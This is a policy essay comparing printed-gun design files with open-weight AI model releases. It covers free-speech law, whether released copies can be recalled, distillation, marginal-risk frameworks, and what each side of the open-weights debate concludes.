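In the 1990s, the digital rights group EFF fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish the principle that "code is speech". It now applies that principle to limits on AI models. On printed guns, EFF objected to giving the government total discretion over what Defense Distributed could post, but accepted that experts disagree about whether a narrower rule would be lawful.

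The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the principle does not cover weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, he says, but even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of numbers. He mentions printed guns only in passing, but his reasoning gives gun files a better claim to protection than weights. According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, other engineers can look at a gun design, spot its flaws and work out how to improve it. The post adds that they could learn just as much from a piece of hardware, which a government may ban without raising a First Amendment issue.

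The courts may settle part of this through a gun case. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on New Jersey's law in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law, the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their own code. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative" code without further proof that it is expressive. A win would help AI developers only if judges thought weights communicated something to people.

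Gun-rights writers have compared AI with guns more broadly. Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* proposes treating AI as Americans treat guns, as a dangerous technology that is safer in many hands than in a few. The essay does not discuss printed guns, and open weights are mentioned only in a reader's comment. The reader credits the victory over encryption controls to software that was "impossible to stop".

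Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy group, also used encryption as a parallel when it urged the US government not to restrict open models. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a competent programmer can write encryption software from published mathematics, much as a competent designer can draw a gun, without needing anything like a base model.

### What they have in common

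| Property | Printed guns | Open-weight models | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the copies | True | True, though few people can run the largest models | Yes |
| Modification is cheap | Editing is cheap, but testing takes time and materials | Cheap for anyone who can run the model | Mostly |
| Contributors use pseudonyms | Most designers do | Many fine-tuners do, but base-model developers are known companies | Partly |
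| Groups reuse each other's work | True | True, on a much larger scale | Yes |
| Copies survive pressure on hosts | True | True, though one host dominates | Mostly |

Gun designs and open model weights are most alike in that published copies cannot all be recalled. When a judge ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing its gun files in 2018, activists used another website, as Meyer (2018) reported within days in *Those Banned 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Now Available on Another Site*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model's weights or make every holder install a safety update.

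A government order to a company can cut off everyone's access to a model that stays on the company's servers, but not to one whose weights are already public. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its two strongest models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, Tech Policy Press reported. They came back 18 days later, according to *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, by the Chinese technology writer 王 (2026).

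However, the largest open-weight models are hard to store and run. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Even at four bits per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Far fewer people will hold a working copy of K3 than of the FGC-9, although a single holder could supply everyone else.

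Gun designs and open model weights are both easy to modify, but for different reasons. A gun designer can change a part because the file is readable, but needs to understand the part to improve it. A developer can improve weights that nobody understands, because training adjusts them automatically. The US telecommunications agency NTIA expected customising a model to become even cheaper relative to training one from scratch.

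Pseudonyms protect gun designers from prison, a risk that most people who fine-tune models do not face. The companies that train base models cannot stay anonymous, and even using another company's base model secretly is difficult. In March 2026 the American company Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2 without saying which base model it was built on. Within 24 hours, as 王 recounts, an outside developer had found a label identifying the base model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A government that wanted to stop the supply of new base models would therefore know which companies to approach.

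Reuse across groups goes further in AI than in gun design. Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of training data, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sharing also saves base-model developers money. Lambert (2026) explains in *How open model ecosystems compound* that most of the computing for a leading model goes to research instead of the final training run. A laboratory that can read its rivals' results therefore has fewer experiments to pay for.

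Modified models depend heavily on one host, Hugging Face, so pressure on that company would disrupt more work than pressure on any gun site. US law may make such pressure difficult. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) points out that putting a Chinese developer on the government's trade blacklist would not stop an American from downloading its published weights, and that the main emergency powers law exempts informational materials.

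### Where they differ

Publishing a model's weights gives away the result of training without the means to repeat it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) separate AI into several components, including computing power, data, source code and weights, and a developer can release the weights without the others. According to Lawfare, users of Meta's Llama 3.2 could adjust the weights but could not retrain the underlying model without the training data. A gun's design file also leaves out a lot, such as the designer's failed attempts, but someone patient can repeat those at home.

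A new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, costs billions of dollars in total, according to Konwinski (2026) in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Few organisations spend that much on a base model and then give it away. The leading open models almost always used to come from Meta, but Lambert (2026) observed in February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, that all the ones people were discussing came from China. A speaker at an event held by CFR, an American foreign policy institute, called Kimi K3 the best open-weight model and cited a joint US-UK assessment that put it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

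Both technologies also need something besides the file. A gun needs ammunition and physical work, and a model needs computing power. Ammunition is easier to license than computing power because cartridges have one main use and have to reach the shooter physically, while computing power has many uses and a customer can rent it from another country.

Governments can still restrict the computing that developers need for new base models, and there is some evidence of how much this slows them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects that to reach 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that American restrictions are already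 delaying another Chinese flagship model, GLM-5.5. Moonshot's figure is a forecast from a company that wants the restrictions lifted, but no one has even a rough estimate of how much restrictions slow the improvement of printed guns.

Restricting open models would affect far more people who mean no harm than restricting gun files would. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August describes open weights as an important part of spreading AI to every sector of the American economy. According to 王, Thomson Reuters and the legal AI company Harvey have moved products onto Chinese open models. A gun file can serve a lawful hobby, at least in the United States, but it has little use apart from making the gun.

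The possible harm is also larger, because one set of weights could help thousands of people at once, while a printed gun arms one person at a time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a model with an expert's knowledge of virology, which might enable untrained people to engineer biological weapons. The blogger Scott Alexander is less alarmed in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, because most bioterrorists have been bad at it and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. That record is only moderately reassuring, since most of those attackers lacked the expert help that a capable model might supply.

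Finally, models go out of date much faster than gun designs. The FGC-9 was still the most common printed gun in police cases five years after its release. By contrast, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten weeks later Moonshot had a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks.

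An outdated model is less useful to a business but may be just as dangerous. The danger from hacking falls most as a model ages, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it would exploit. The danger from biology falls much less, because nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses the way they fix software.

### If every developer stopped releasing weights

If every developer of base models stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the existing models would remain, and people would go on fine-tuning, merging and compressing them. They could also use distillation, training one model on another's answers, to copy abilities from closed models that companies still sold access to.

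Distillation is probably the most powerful of these methods. The security think tank CNAS (2026) argues that it lets Chinese developers improve faster and further than they could alone, and that once one developer has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its model freely. The White House's science adviser said in July 2026 that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

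Even if the accusation is true, it is weak evidence of what hobbyists could do. Moonshot had its own huge base model and the chips to train it, and it attributes much of K3's efficiency to its own engineering. Stout reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A volunteer community would struggle to operate on that scale. Distillation is also getting harder because Anthropic introduced new safeguards against it in October, as Zhou (2026) describes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

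Composer 2 is better evidence of what further training can do with another company's model. Cursor trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 extensively and got a model good enough to sell as its own. But Cursor was earning about $167 million a month, and it wanted a model only for coding. The model could have improved a lot at coding and little or not at all at other tasks.

If releases stopped, open models would probably improve but fall further behind closed ones. Alexander puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. If nobody improved the open models after releases stopped, the gap would be 18 months a year later. If fine-tuning and distillation recovered a third of that year's progress, the gap would be 14 months. The one-third is invented, and no evidence cited here establishes the true figure.

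Alexander writes in a footnote that people who hold open weights can "use it but not improve upon it". This is about right if improving means advancing the frontier, but too strong as a general statement. Improvements over the released version also matter to anyone worried about dangerous abilities, because a model that was just short of dangerous at release might need only a small gain to become dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that later improvements can take a model well beyond what its evaluators saw.

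A new developer might also step in. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* argues that only a group of companies paying jointly could provide stable long-term funding for near-frontier open models. Companies that had lost their supply of open models would have a good reason to form such a group, but this would take time, and whoever had stopped the other developers could presumably find the new one too.

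The 2013 takedown resembled the situation with open model weights more than people tend to notice. Stopping Defense Distributed removed most of the organised supply of new gun designs, but Derwood, JStark and others could design guns without it. Their equivalents in AI would need billions of dollars to train new models.

### If one developer stopped and the others continued

The result is very different if only one developer stops. Fine-tuners moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's within about two years, and open models kept getting better. If Moonshot stopped, fine-tuners could turn to Alibaba, which said in July that it would publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. They would have to remake their adapters and would lose whatever lead Moonshot had over the next best developer. That might set them back some months, but it would not limit what they could eventually do.

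The popular reading of the gun case carries over best to this situation. However, it assumes that developers decide separately, whereas the strongest ones all answer to the same government. Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that it did not regard K3 or its recent rivals as an unacceptable risk. The Straits Times opinion piece *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the export controls China proposed in October as a way of showing that it can cut off the supply.

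If Beijing banned the release of open models, developers elsewhere would keep releasing them, but the best new open model would probably be much weaker. American companies might quickly make up some of the difference if they saw an opportunity. A ban by Washington alone would do much less. Lambert (2026) argues in *6 months to live for open models* that a bad actor could easily get a model that was banned in the United States but still available in China.

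### What a release adds

Because the two situations differ, many researchers judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out this framework. According to Public Knowledge, NTIA used it in July 2024, when the agency found too little evidence to justify restricting weights and recommended monitoring instead. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus behind the framework.

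OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows how the test works. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss. On this measure, publishing gpt-oss added little to what anyone could already download.

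Printed guns show that how much a published file adds to what a person can already do depends on the person. The Liberator added almost nothing for an American who could buy a factory-made handgun cheaply. The FGC-9 added a great deal for a German with no licence and no criminal contacts, but much less for a gangster in the same city.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. Each group finds an adequate substitute for a withheld AI model at some average rate λ per year, so its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Releasing the model raises that chance to 100%, an increase of e^(−λt). The table uses the paper's baseline rates, which are assumptions, over one year. The paper treats the rate for opportunists as close to zero.

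| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Withholding a model therefore delays defenders more than the attackers with the most resources, and delays casual attackers most of all. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since casual attackers might then do more harm than defenders prevent. His rates also depend on what other developers do. If comparable open models keep appearing, withholding delays almost nobody, because casual attackers can download one of those, but if every developer stops releasing them, it delays casual attackers for a long time.

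The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that most evaluations omit the test's comparison with existing tools, and that a comparison made on release day cannot show how much harm the model will cause after people fine-tune it. It proposes evaluating the model again whenever its abilities change significantly.

Small additions can also accumulate. If ten developers in turn each publish a model one point more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added almost nothing, but the tenth model is nine points more dangerous than the first. Using a closed model as the baseline causes a related problem, because its owner can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. Publishing an open copy of the same model would make its abilities permanently available, even if it added no new ones.

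### What each side concludes

Both sides of the open-weights debate accept that nobody can recall a copy once a model is released. Those who want more caution conclude that the decision has to come before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* says irreversibility makes every step before release more important, and *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it irresponsible to publish a model that could help create weapons of mass destruction. Each developer currently makes that choice without shared standards, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

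Supporters of release conclude that restriction is futile. In a clip broadcast in WNYC Studios' *The Battle Over 3-D Guns*, Cody Wilson said of his gun files, "You can adjust your politics to this reality." Alexander notes that supporters of open weights have borrowed a gun-rights slogan, warning that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Stout would leave weights unrestricted and make companies guard access to their closed models, because they can see large-scale copying as it happens.

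The futility argument also holds only if improvement would continue without the publisher, which for AI depends on some capable developer continuing to publish base models. Lambert, who supports open models, accepts that a global agreement could put a ceiling on them, but thinks the world is nowhere near one. He may well be right, but that is a political judgement, and the experience with printed guns provides little support for it, because no government could ever have stopped gun design by reaching an agreement with a handful of companies.

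Deciding early works only to the extent that other developers do the same, because one careful developer achieves little by holding back a model if a rival publishes something similar a month later. This may be why some proposals focus on the supply of chips and computing, where a few governments can act without everyone's consent. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. European governments relied on similar reasoning when they licensed gun barrels. That worked until somebody found a way to make the barrel at home, which nobody is close to doing with advanced chips.

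Alexander would wait, because he expects the first serious harm from an open model to be limited and governments to ban further releases soon afterwards. The dependence on base models makes waiting more reasonable than it would be for guns, because a late ban could still hold open models fairly close to the level they had reached. But the model that caused the harm would stay in circulation, so the plan depends on his guess that the first disaster will be small.
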